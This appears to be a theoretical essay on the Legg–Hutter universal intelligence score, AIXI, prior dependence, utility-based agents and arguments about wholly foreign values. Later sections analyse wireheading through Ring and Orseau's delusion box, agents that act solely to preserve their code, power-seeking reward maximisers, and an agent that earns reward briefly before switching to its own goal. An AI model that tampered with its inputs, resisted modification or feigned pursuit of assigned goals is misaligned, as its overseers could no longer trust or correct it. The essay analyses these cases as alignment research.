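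AIXI can perform very poorly with a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and a policy π gets only every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the digits right, while someone guessing by coin toss gets half on average. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI could likewise play a poor one forever without trying the others.

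The constant introduced by changing the reference machine matters more for agents than for predictors, because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent avoids an action because of its prior, it may never learn that the prior was wrong. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes this problem, since it has no reason to fear being trapped later without reward. With a horizon that short, AIXI predicts sequences successfully.

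### What the bad priors do to the score

AIXI is certain to get the highest score only if it and the score use the same universal prior. If the score uses ξ, somebody could pick a computable policy that scores close to the minimum and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy. If ε is small enough, AIXI will copy the policy as long as the rewards make any noticeable difference to the score, so its score will also be close to the minimum.

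One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the score's reference machine to favour other agents. For example, an environment could give zero reward for ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward for ever after any other first action. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, even that of doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the score uses the dogmatic prior for that policy.

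AIXI had another claim to be the best agent, which did not depend on the prior. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. Suppose a rival beats policy π in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. One can build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 for ever to an agent that takes π's action and 0 for ever to any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. In the Two Coins Game, even "always guess none" is Pareto optimal, because some computable environment gives full reward for ever to players whose first guess is "none".

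Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective. Their proofs show that terrible universal priors exist. They don't establish whether the priors people would actually choose disagree much. Leike and Hutter describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by assigning machines probabilities based on how briefly other machines can simulate them, but he proved that no stable set of probabilities exists.

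Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but someone must still choose the standard machine. This restriction may not exclude the dogmatic priors either. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only about 7 bits to run programs for the ordinary one. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is short if π is "do nothing".

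Changing the agent is a more direct remedy. *BayesExp*, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores more than AIXI does, and its average performance approaches the best possible from its current position whatever the reference machine. But it could meet that standard by entering a trap where its actions make no difference, because it would then be doing as well as any agent in the trap could. To depend less on the prior, it must also take actions that it estimates are probably very harmful or dangerous, and few people would want a real machine to behave this way.

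### Letting the environments vote

Samuel Alexander, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, cites the dependence on a reference machine as one of two problems with the Legg–Hutter score. The other is that simple environments dominate it. He notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score. The number 100 is only illustrative, and the real threshold would depend on the machine, but some threshold must exist because the weights have a finite total.

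Alexander's alternative compares two agents by holding an election among environments. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward there, however large the margin, or for a tie. He argues that the margin means little because one could multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without changing anything else about it.

The rule for counting the votes comes from the theory of elections. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that, with finitely many voters and at least three options, any rule that meets two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. The group must prefer one option to another if every voter does, and its choice between two options may depend only on how the voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet both conditions without a dictator, and each corresponds to a *free ultrafilter*.

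An ultrafilter is a list of winning coalitions of voters. If a coalition wins, so does any larger coalition that includes it. If two coalitions win, the voters they share also form a winning coalition. However the voters are split into two groups, exactly one group wins. An ultrafilter is free if no single voter can win alone, which means no finite group can win either. There are finitely many environments of 100 bits or fewer, so if each environment votes only once, they can't decide the election.

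Comparing agents by a vote among environments keeps simple environments from dominating, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of which coalitions win. Alexander imagines a team of two agents that acts as one member if its first observation is an even number and as the other if it is odd. He proves that such a team always ties with one of its members, because either the "even" environments or the "odd" ones must form a winning coalition, and the other votes then make no difference. Alexander adds that a contrived reference machine could have nearly the same effect on the Legg–Hutter score by making all the "odd" environments very complex.

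The same two agents can also rank in opposite orders under different ultrafilters or different lists of environments. Alexander sees this as an advantage, since each choice might measure a different kind of intelligence. Nobody could use the method in practice, because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that it is impossible to exhibit one.

### Early attempts at measurement

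Two attempts to turn universal intelligence into a usable test, from 2010 and 2011, show what happens when someone has to pick the environments. The agents involved were small learning programs, so we can learn little from them about current AI systems.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner could stop at any point and still have an estimate, which would improve with more time. Like Υ, the test conveys its goals through rewards. It chooses environments to suit the intelligence the subject has shown so far.

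Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also changed which environments count. Each environment must distinguish between agents, react immediately, and balance good and bad rewards so that the scores can be combined fairly. Complex environments matter more than in Υ. They say the test measures general intelligence if unbiased universal machines generate the environments, but this condition assumes that the problem of choosing a reference machine has been solved.

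A prototype by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used much simpler environments, with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. They compared people with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Joel Veness report that people did no better than the algorithm, and suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If they are right, the result reflects the environments more than the relative intelligence of people and Q-learning. The team behind the test also looked for more lifelike environments. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists a 2011 paper on a "Darwin-Wallace distribution", meant to be a more realistic basis for choosing them.

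Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, uses a modified version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The test generates programs at random and runs each one as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to be generated, so simpler environments get more weight. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's action and outputs an observation and a reward, which is scaled to between −100 and +100. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, since they might never finish. One bit in each program decides whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

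Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs at a time. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the scores came out in the order they expected:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward but ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
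5. HLQ(λ), which is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI and the highest scorer.

In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The order of the other agents stayed the same.

The ranking also stayed similar when Legg and Veness made small changes to the machine. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, reversed the order of reward and observation, and allowed more computation in each cycle. This is only weak evidence that sensible machines produce sensible rankings, since all these machines were variants of one language. They acknowledge that they tried only one reference machine and call the dependence on it perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

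Legg and Veness also looked at which environments their reference machine gave the most weight. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible. A machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that agents would meet each challenge about as often as they would in reality.

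### Tasks of human interest

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a guide. It supports their idea that intelligence is a continuum, with human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) at one point and artificial superintelligence (ASI) well above it. Because any line between the two would be somewhat arbitrary, they say they do not need exact thresholds.

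Their working definitions refer to people throughout. An AGI performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain "of human interest and activity". They illustrate the ASI standard with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

They also allow that one could limit the score to tasks of human interest or make such tasks more probable. Choosing a suitable reference machine is one way to make them more probable. Genewein and colleagues observe that theorists often dismiss this choice because any universal machine can simulate any other using a program of fixed length, but think the choice may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on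 it. The data would then largely serve the purpose of the prior, but somebody would still have to decide which sources were interesting.

These proposals affect goals as well as surroundings, because each environment includes its own reward rule. Two environments could share the same workshop, with one rewarding the number of paperclips made and the other rewarding the contentment of the people who use them. If the contentment rule takes 30 more bits to write, the paperclip environment gets about a billion times the weight. On a machine with a built-in instruction for measuring contentment, the contentment environment could get more weight instead. Goals can't all have the same weight, for the same reason that environments can't.

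Legg and Hutter are right that their formula mentions no human trait and requires no human ability, but it isn't neutral between goals. On any reference machine, some goals have shorter descriptions than others, and an agent raises its score more by being good at pursuing those. Legg and Hutter wanted simplicity, rather than human preferences, to set the weights, but people still have to choose the machine that defines simplicity.

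Restricting the tasks to those of human interest would make this choice explicit. That would suit Genewein and colleagues, who want to know how AI might come to outperform people at things people care about. But it would be a poor way to compare all possible minds, because an agent that excelled only at tasks of no interest to humans would score zero.

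## Whose goals the score counts

In universal intelligence, the environment includes the reward rule, so it determines what counts as success. Legg and Hutter describe the goal as "implicitly defined by the environment". An examiner can set a different task by changing only the environment. Υ therefore measures how well an agent pursues goals that come from outside it, and no term in the formula represents what the agent itself wants.

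Legg and Hutter knew that this was a simplification. They point out that the universe does not itself reward particular agents. The pain of touching a hot stove arises in the person, not in the stove, which suggests that reward belongs inside the agent. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For their purposes, they think it is enough to treat this system as part of the environment.

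Even with a separate goal system, somebody else would define the agent's rewards. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense while having no goal, or no desire to affect its environment. They set such agents aside because nobody could observe their intelligence and it would make no practical difference. Bostrom's paperclip machine, by contrast, pursues a goal, and anyone could watch it succeed, but that success raises its Υ score only if paperclips happen to bring reward.

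### An agent that ignores its rewards

In an imaginary workshop, an agent chooses in each cycle whether to make a paperclip. The environment gives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A twin environment is identical except that it gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the first gives r, so it rewards every cycle in which the agent makes no paperclip.

| Policy | Value in the workshop | Value in the twin | Average |
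|---|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Try both, then repeat whichever paid | about 0.99 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

The same thing happens in any environment to any policy that never reads the reward. To prove it, we can go back to discounting, the fixed shrinking of later rewards that Legg and Hutter rejected. Dividing by Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, where γ is the shrinking factor, gives an agent that earns 1 in every cycle a value of exactly 1:

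V(π, μ) = expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / Γ

The twin μ′ gives the same observations as μ. A policy that ignores rewards can't tell the two apart, so it takes the same actions with the same probabilities in both. Replacing each r with 1 − r gives

V(π, μ′) = expected value of (γ(1 − r₁) + γ²(1 − r₂) + …) / Γ = 1 − V(π, μ)

If both environments have weight w, together they add wV + w(1 − V) = w to the score, whatever V is. That is half of the 2w that a perfect result in both would add. Every computable environment has a computable twin, so if each environment has the same weight as its twin, a policy that ignores rewards gets exactly half of the total weight. However capable it is, it scores the same as a policy that does nothing.

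This proof needs discounting, because the total reward from a twin that gave a reward of 1 − r in every cycle would soon exceed 1. It also needs the workshop and its twin to have equal weights. On some reference machines, the twin's program will be a few bits longer because it has to include the subtraction. If it is three bits longer, the original workshop counts eight times as much as its twin, so the paperclip maker's weighted average rises to about 0.89 and the idle machine's falls to about 0.11. On a reference machine that gave the twin the shorter program, the idle machine would score higher, although neither had become more skilful.

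### Negative intelligence

Alexander and Hutter's version of the score, in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), avoids both difficulties by allowing punishments. Rewards can lie between −1 and 1, and each environment has a mirror image that gives a reward of −r where the original gives r. If an environment's total reward always lies between −1 and 1, so does its mirror image's, and discounting is unnecessary. They exclude environments in which the total never converges, such as one that alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 forever.

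Alexander and Hutter make the weights equal by altering the reference machine so that every program begins with a bit that determines whether the sign of the rewards is reversed, as in the AIQ test. An environment and its mirror image then have shortest programs of the same length. This works for any reference machine if the encoding of histories meets a mild technical condition.

Agents have mirror images too. The mirror image of π, written π̄, acts as π would if every reward so far had had the opposite sign, so it applies all of π's ingenuity to being punished. In any environment, π̄ earns exactly the negative of what π earns in that environment's mirror image. Mirror images have equal weights and the sum includes them all, so

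Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way when the sign of every reward is flipped. Its score must therefore equal its own negative, which means the score is 0. The agent loses as much in the environment with flipped rewards as it gains by luck in the original.

Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that a sensible score should have this symmetry. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, then behaves as π throughout if it lands heads or as π̄ if it lands tails. Swapping heads and tails makes no meaningful difference, so the swapped agent should get the same score. But the swapped agent is also the first one's mirror image. Since one seeks what the other avoids, it would be strange for them to have the same score unless that score were 0. Alexander and Hutter call this premise natural and reasonable but don't claim it is a law. If it holds, the coin-tosser scores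 0, and the scores of π and π̄ must cancel out.

The symmetric score assigns a strongly negative intelligence to an agent that is brilliant at collecting punishments, which is an odd way to describe an expert. Getting every answer wrong in a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every answer right, and an examiner might reasonably assume that the candidate meant to do it. Alexander and Hutter quote Socrates's observation that an ignorant person who tries to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while someone who knows the truth can lie every time. The uncle who plays the Two Coins Game to lose could show the same kind of skill if he kept count of the heads, as a good player does, and always switched to the guess least likely to win.

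One remedy is to ignore the sign and use |Υ|, which measures how consistently an agent drives its rewards to either extreme. Alexander and Hutter think this would fit better with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and they treat Υ and |Υ| as equally valid measures of two different things. An agent with a very negative score could even be useful, since anyone who knew the score was negative could reverse the agent's rewards and have a good agent. However, Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric reference machine on which no program can work out the sign of every agent's score, and they leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

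Dropping the sign raises the score only of agents that work against the reward. If the paperclip machine ignores reward, its score is 0 with or without the sign. So |Υ| can be high for an agent that pursues the exact opposite of whatever goal an environment sets, but not for one that pursues an unrelated goal.

The score also undervalues an agent that wants only a moderate amount of reward. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander considers copies of agents, altered to do nothing once their total reward reaches a chosen figure. If rewards are never negative and doing nothing earns nothing, such a copy can never outrank the original in his elections among environments, even though it may have got everything it wanted. If rewards can be negative, the original may later lose what it has earned, and Alexander concludes that the ranking should then depend on how averse to risk we are.

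### Earning reward as a means

An agent with foreign goals can still have reason to seek reward. A paperclip machine that expected its examiners to give a factory to the highest scorer would try to earn as much reward as possible. Υ depends only on the policy, so if this machine acts the same way as an agent that wants reward for its own sake, it gets the same score.

An agent can even come close to the maximum score while spending almost all of its time on something else. Suppose the score is discounted with γ = 0.95, and an agent copies the version of AIXI that maximises it. After 200 cycles, the agent switches to making paperclips for ever. Rewards after cycle 200 add at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035, to an agent's value. Even if the paperclips never earn the agent any reward, its value in every environment is within about 0.000035 of AIXI's, and its overall score is equally close. The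 same strategy works without discounting if the agent waits longer before it switches.

A high Υ is therefore strong evidence that an agent can earn reward, but weak evidence that it wants reward. A score near zero on the symmetric version is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to earn reward or may not care about it.

### Agents with their own utility functions

Theorists give an ideal agent a goal of its own by replacing the reward with a utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* formally describes AIXI as the special case in which the utility of a history is the reward that the environment has just sent. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described a general agent with three parts: a prior over environments, a utility function u that gives each history a number, and a horizon function that sets how much each future step counts.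 The agent takes the action with the highest expected total of future utility, weighted by the horizon function.

They compared four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions. The first maximises reward, the second pursues a goal it recognises from its observations, the third tries to predict its next observation correctly, and the fourth, which Orseau designed, seeks knowledge.

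The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior weight of the environments consistent with the history h. Suppose it starts with four equally likely environments. If an action has the same result in all four, ρ stays at 1 and the agent learns nothing. If an action has one result in two of them and a different result in the other two, ρ falls to one half, so the agent prefers that action.

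That definition suits environments without chance. When chance is involved, two kinds of knowledge-seeker behave differently, as Leike and Hutter explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). An entropy-seeking agent wants observations that it thought improbable, while an information-seeking agent wants observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. If both watch a screen that shows fair coin tosses, the entropy-seeker can watch forever, because each outcome had a probability of only one half. The information-seeker gains less and less as it becomes sure that the coin is fair, so it turns to something else.

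Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that neither agent has to balance exploring against using what it already knows, because exploring is its only goal. In every deterministic computable environment, both kinds learn to act as well as possible by their own standard.

A knowledge-seeker would score 0 on the symmetric version of Υ, the same as an agent that does nothing, if its own prior gave mirror-image environments equal weight. It uses its rewards only as data for understanding its surroundings, and a punishment is as informative as a reward. Reversing the sign of every reward would not change its choices, so it is its own mirror image, and the proof that agents that ignore their rewards score 0 also applies to it.

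Much more general goals are possible. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI maximise any utility function that meets a continuity condition. One of their reasons is practical: an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose, so designers might prefer to specify its goal directly. Their agent keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and follows

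the policy π that maximises: expected value of u(h), where h is the whole history that π produces in ξ

The environments no longer need to send rewards at all.

A utility function is *continuous* if a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as we like. More exactly, for any infinite history ω, the highest and lowest utility among all histories that share its first n steps must both approach u(ω) as n grows.

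Suppose a machine sees itself make at most one paperclip per step, and values a paperclip made in step t at 2^(−t). All the paperclips after step n are then worth at most 2^(−n) in total, so the machine's utility function is continuous. A machine that wants only to make infinitely many paperclips has a utility function that is not continuous, because no finite number of steps determines whether it will succeed.

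When u is continuous, an optimal policy exists. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the upper limit over all policies. Each step has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions, so infinitely many of these policies agree on the first step, infinitely many of those also agree on the second, and so on. These agreed steps define a single policy. Because u is continuous, differences in the distant future hardly affect it, so this policy's expected utility equals the upper limit.

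Without continuity there may be no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. It is worth 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Whatever step the agent chooses, it would have got more by waiting one step longer, but if it waits for ever it gets nothing. Continuity fails here because waiting for ever is worth 0, while a history in which the agent waits for 100 steps and then collects the reward is worth more than 0.99. If the reward also halved in value with every step, collecting at step 2 would be best.

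A paperclip machine that earns reward as a means could fall into the same trap, postponing its paperclips forever because it could always build a larger factory first. A continuous goal guarantees that a best policy exists, but a best policy can also exist without one. For example, the goal of making one paperclip at some point is discontinuous, but a machine can achieve it immediately.

An agent's utility function may also have to cover histories that stop. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing observations after a certain point, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one is equally likely to give 2 or kill the agent. If rewards halve in value with each step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth two-thirds. This assumes that death has a value of 0, which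 makes it the worst outcome when all rewards are positive. If rewards can be negative, the agent may prefer death. Alexander and Hutter make the same point with slot machines: a player should never leave one that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of a program's output usually means the agent's death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. In the version they develop, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, though they admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

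### The delusion box

Someone who loves paperclips wants paperclips to exist and would not be satisfied by a convincing picture of them. The utility functions above apply to histories of actions and perceptions, so they may not be able to capture this difference.

Ring and Orseau explore it with an imaginary *delusion box* that sits between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent can also give the box a program that rewrites the agent's observations before they arrive. The box represents any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as tampering with the hardware that delivers its rewards.

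The reward-maximising agent programs the box to always show a reward of 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, being just over two-thirds sure that it has the box is enough.

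The goal-seeking agent uses the box too, because its goal is defined on its observations. It fakes the sight of success if that is faster than succeeding. The prediction-seeking agent feeds itself an easily predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove them as theorems. They add that the reward maximiser can change its reward and leave its other observations intact, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate observations of the world.

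These agents show that maximising reward is different from pursuing what the designer meant to reward. Giving an agent its own goal, as with the goal-seeker, does not remove this difference if the goal depends only on what the agent observes. The difference is even greater when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Once it can set its own reward to the maximum, it can lose reward only by losing the ability to keep doing so. Designers could therefore choose rewards for entirely human purposes and still get a machine that acted as if it cared only about survival.

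In a 1954 experiment, rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box does much the same. As a remedy, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's utility function should apply to a model of the world that the agent builds from its observations. His short 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains the idea with his own motives. Hibbard writes that he does not take up methamphetamine because he can foresee that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. In the same way, a paperclip machine with a model-based goal could foresee that programming the box would not add any paperclips to the world.

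The remedy works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Wyeth and Hutter's framework can represent goals of this kind. Its histories include the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a utility function can withhold credit for paperclips that appear after the agent has programmed the box to show them. It can also rate each history by the number of paperclips the agent would expect to exist given that history. It cannot distinguish between two worlds that would always look the same to the agent, so in such cases the agent has to rely on its prior.

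### Changing the goal and keeping the rest

Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's methods of prediction and planning work for any continuous utility function. One could replace a function that counts paperclips with one that counts contented people, leave the rest of the definition unchanged, and an optimal policy would still exist. Neither the mixture of environments nor the maximisation favours human goals over foreign ones, which is why ideal agents are useful in arguments for orthogonality.

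However, the construction assumes, rather than proves, that goals are separate from intelligence. A mathematician chooses u, and although the agent keeps learning about its environment forever, what it learns never changes u. Someone who believes that fully understanding the world would change what an agent wants can therefore accept the theorem but deny that this agent understands the world in the relevant sense. The agent also has unlimited computation, so the theorem does not show whether a machine of realistic size could pursue every such goal equally well.

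An optimal policy is optimal only by the agent's own beliefs. With a dogmatic prior, an AIXI that values paperclips might sit still for ever because it is convinced that any movement leads to hell, and it would still satisfy the definition. We could still identify its goal, because the utility function u is part of its definition and produces its choices. When we can observe an agent only from outside, we have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and any behaviour fits some utility function.

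## What it means for values to be wholly foreign

We could describe a visitor from another planet as having foreign values if it wanted nothing that any human wants, if it saw no reason to care about facts that strike us as obviously important, or if it acted in ways that we couldn't recognise as wanting anything. An argument that one of these cases is impossible may not apply to the others.

An agent has *foreign ends* if it shares none of our final goals.

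An agent has *foreign reasons* if it does not accept as reasons the things that we accept. We can often see other people's reasons without sharing their ends. Someone with no interest in stamps understands why a rare stamp gives a collector a reason to go to an auction. But an agent with foreign reasons might know that a short cut crosses a busy playground, and predict exactly what driving through it would do, without counting this against the short cut.

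It has *unintelligible preferences* if we can't make sense of its behaviour as preferring some things to others.

A capable agent could not reject all our reasons. It has to act as if evidence supports beliefs, and as if a means that works is better than one that doesn't, or it would seldom achieve anything. Its reasons can therefore differ wholly from ours only on which ends are worth pursuing.

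### Paperclips and pebbles

The paperclip machine's ends are foreign, and so are its reasons, at least those concerning ends. If it learned that a new factory would poison a river, it would use the information to predict protests and lawsuits, but the poisoning would not in itself count against the factory. But its preferences are easier to understand than most people's, because it always prefers more paperclips to fewer.

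Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented a more puzzling case in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members eat, mate and work only to sort more pebbles. They agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct and that a heap of 8 is absurd, but they can't say why. An ancient leader declared 91 correct, and later generations scattered his heaps. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

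The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, so heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are incorrect. Some readers missed the rule until another reader mentioned it in the comments. The sorters' preferences look arbitrary until one notices the rule. One can then tell them that a heap of 8,633 pebbles would be incorrect before they build it, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. So when we find an agent's preferences unintelligible, they may follow a rule we have not found yet.

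Understanding a rule doesn't make anyone want to follow it. In Yudkowsky's parable, the pebble sorters expect any superintelligent machine to see which heaps are correct and build those. But a machine could work out at once that the sorters like heaps with a prime number of pebbles and still have no interest in pebbles. Yudkowsky is mocking the same expectation about human morality.

### Tuesdays, mud and radios

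Some philosophers describe people who are ordinary except for one strange preference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the pain will be his. Parfit thought this indifference irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

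Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguished two interpretations of the story. On one, his preferences change at midnight as Tuesday begins, so they conflict with his earlier ones and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation for that day. On Tuesday morning he would gladly pay to postpone it to the following Tuesday, and a week later he would pay again. On the other interpretation, he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes, so he never regrets his choice and his preferences are consistent.

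Street argues that we find the man irrational because we picture an ordinary person with one odd habit, which would conflict with much else that he cares about. To judge whether the indifference itself is a mistake, she says, we have to imagine someone in whom it conflicts with nothing, whom she calls an ideally coherent eccentric. Once we fully imagine such a person, she thinks, it no longer seems strange to say that he has no reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays, because people's reasons depend on what they happen to value. Moral realists who believe that some reasons apply to every agent would disagree, but they can accept that such a man could exist. A utility function that counts pain on every day except Tuesday describes him exactly. His case is also one in which an agent has a foreign reason without foreign ends, since he dislikes pain as much as anyone on the other six days.

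The next two examples concern when a disposition counts as wanting something. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything. We would try to find out what he sees in it, perhaps by asking whether the mud is a symbol or whether he enjoys the feel of it. Anscombe thought that if he rejected every such suggestion, we would no longer understand his claim to want it. In her view, a person must see something good about what he wants, but it need not actually be good.

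In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn described a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off. He does not want to hear music or news, and he does not dislike silence. Quinn argued that this disposition gives the man no reason at all to turn on a radio, because he sees nothing good in doing so.

We can predict what the man will do with a radio as reliably as we can predict what the paperclip machine will do with steel, but we can't see the appeal from his point of view. If understanding a preference requires seeing its appeal, the paperclip machine's preferences may be unintelligible too. But Anscombe also wrote that the basic sign of wanting is trying to get, and the machine tries very hard to get paperclips. Its plans matter more to anyone who has to deal with it than whether it finds paperclips appealing.

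### The argument from interpretation

Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave reasons to doubt that any agent's mind could be completely foreign to ours. Both asked how an interpreter can work out what someone believes and wants from what that person does. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson held that to make sense of other people, we must look for an interpretation on which they are consistent, believe what is true and love what is good, all by our own standards. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis proposed a similar principle of charity, which says that we should represent a person as believing and desiring what we do, or perhaps what we would have believed and desired in that person's place.

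Applied to foreign values, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent has beliefs and desires only if someone who knew all the facts about its behaviour and circumstances could interpret it as having them.
2. Behaviour alone does not settle the interpretation, because we can always make up for a change in the beliefs we attribute by changing the desires.
3. An interpreter therefore has to assume that the agent is mostly consistent, mostly right about the world, and mostly wants what it is reasonable to want.
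4. So any agent with beliefs and desires is mostly like this, by our standards.

A man who takes a carton from the fridge and drinks from it illustrates the second premise. He may want milk and believe the carton holds milk, or he may equally want to drink paint and believe it holds paint. We choose the first interpretation because it gives him a true belief and a sensible desire.

Lewis later made the point with a stranger example, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). If somebody looks after her health, we say that she wants a long life. But her behaviour might fit equally well with wanting a long life if she wasn't born on a Monday, and a life that lasts an even number of weeks if she was. Lewis thought that principles of charity rule out the second desire, and that these principles are part of what it means to have a desire at all.

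If the premises are true, nothing could have preferences that no possible interpreter could understand. Something that behaved so erratically would have no preferences. But it does not follow that *we* could understand every agent. Suppose a machine stores a billion random numbers, one for each possible outcome, and always chooses the outcome with the highest number. In the theory of utility-based agents, this table of numbers is a valid utility function. By watching the machine, we could learn how it ranks the outcomes it has already faced, but we could never predict how it would rank a new one. Davidson and Lewis could either deny that the table represents desires or accept that some desires are unintelligible to us in practice.

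The argument is weaker against foreign ends. An observer who saw the paperclip machine order steel, repair its presses and turn down a contract to make staples could conclude that it wants paperclips by assuming that it is consistent and mostly right about steel and presses. Davidson could point out that the observer also assumes some familiar desires, such as wanting the presses to work, but these are instrumental goals. The overlap in desires that interpretation requires need not include any final goals.

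Lewis's wording makes the demand even weaker. If charity lets us attribute to an agent the desires we would have had in its place, and its place includes having been built and trained to make paperclips, then we may be able to interpret it as wanting paperclips.

Interpreting an agent requires that it respond to evidence and choose sensible means, which any capable agent does, even one with foreign reasons. Only the last part of the third premise, that the agent mostly wants reasonable things, could require it to accept our reasons for adopting ends, and the observer could interpret the agent without assuming this.

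### What behaviour leaves open

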